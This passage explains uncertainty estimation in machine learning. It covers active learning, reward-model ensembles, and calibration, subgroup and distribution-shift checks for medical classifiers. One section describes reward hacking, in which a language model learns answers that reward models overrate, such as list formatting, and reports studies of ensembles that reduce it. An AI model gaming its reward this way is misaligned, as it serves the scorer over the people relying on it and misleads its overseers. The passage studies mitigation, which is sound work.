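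Depeweg and colleagues compared epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty as a way to choose which new data to collect on three artificial problems. Epistemic uncertainty gave a better test log-likelihood on two of them (−1.79 against −1.92, and 1.18 against 0.57) and about the same on the third. Choosing by total uncertainty wastes measurements on inputs whose outcomes are noisy however well the network has learned the function. The opposite holds in medical referral, where noisy cases are often the ones a doctor should see.

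### Reward models that share an error

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The language model may learn to give answers that the reward model rates too highly, which is called reward hacking. Developers can reduce it by scoring answers with an ensemble of reward models, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree.

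The benefit of averaging several reward models depends on how much of their error is shared. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, with a true reward of 0, and each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score from a single model is about 3.2, all of it error. If five models make independent errors, the highest average score is about 1.4. But if they share an error with a standard deviation of 0.8, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest average is about 2.7. Adding more models cannot bring it below about 2.6, and their disagreement does not reflect the shared error.

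Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When they generated many answers and picked the one with the best score, taking the ensemble's lowest score for each answer or penalising disagreement among its members improved the chosen answer by up to 70%, as measured by the larger model.

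Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same errors, such as favouring answers formatted as lists. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Random observation weights on the preference data would not remove a preference for lists if most of the human comparisons show it.

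### Checks before relying on the spread

A user should run the final checks after any recalibration, on data not used for it. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, temperature scaling, which is meant to improve calibration, raised the test ECE from 0.25 to 0.33.

Coverage needs checking within each important subgroup and in the tail. For the biopsy decision, this means comparing predicted probabilities near 0.02 with how often those patients have the disease. Distinguishing a true risk of 0.03 from the 0.02 threshold takes about 1,200 patients with predictions in that range, which gives a standard error of 0.005. For a numerical outcome, if the 99% intervals are accurate, about 10 of 1,000 test cases should fall outside them, and 17 or more would do so only about 3% of the time.

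The test set of Koole and colleagues shows how easily an overall check can miss a subgroup. On a scale of six skin types from light to dark, the fourth and fifth types each had three to six malignant lesions, and the darkest had practically none. Even if a network detected six out of six malignant lesions, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 malignant lesions with no misses.

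To check stability, the user can train two sets of draws with different seeds and count how many decisions change. The two sets can have similar ECEs even if some patients cross the threshold. If the draws for a patient have a standard deviation of 0.01, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.003, so decisions will often change for patients whose average is near the 0.02 threshold. Repeating some runs with the same observation weights but new seeds shows how much of the spread comes from training. Jain and Bates found that training caused most of the spread in all four of their tasks, so runs that share one seed may give a spread that is much too small.

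Thresholds estimated from data need the same test. Sadib and colleagues used five different splits of the data, with 400 images each time, to choose the probability below which they would suggest no biopsy. The chosen threshold ranged from 0.010 to 0.378. A threshold derived from the costs of errors avoids this instability, but it is useful only if the probabilities near it are accurate.

The test on shifted data should use cases from another hospital, a later period or a new type of equipment, with the networks and thresholds left unchanged. The user should measure both the share of cases referred and the number of events missed among cases that bypass review. The thyroid system referred twice as many cases on the new dataset, which would have alerted its users. The eye-disease system's referral rate stayed near 20% while the system missed hundreds of cases, so a user who watched only that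 rate would have had no warning.

Finding errors that all the draws share takes a different test, in which the user changes a feature that should not affect the answer. Koole and colleagues noticed that almost all of their most confident non-malignant predictions were for images with a measurement marker that a doctor had placed beside the lesion. Cropping out the marker and running the networks again would show whether they rely on it.
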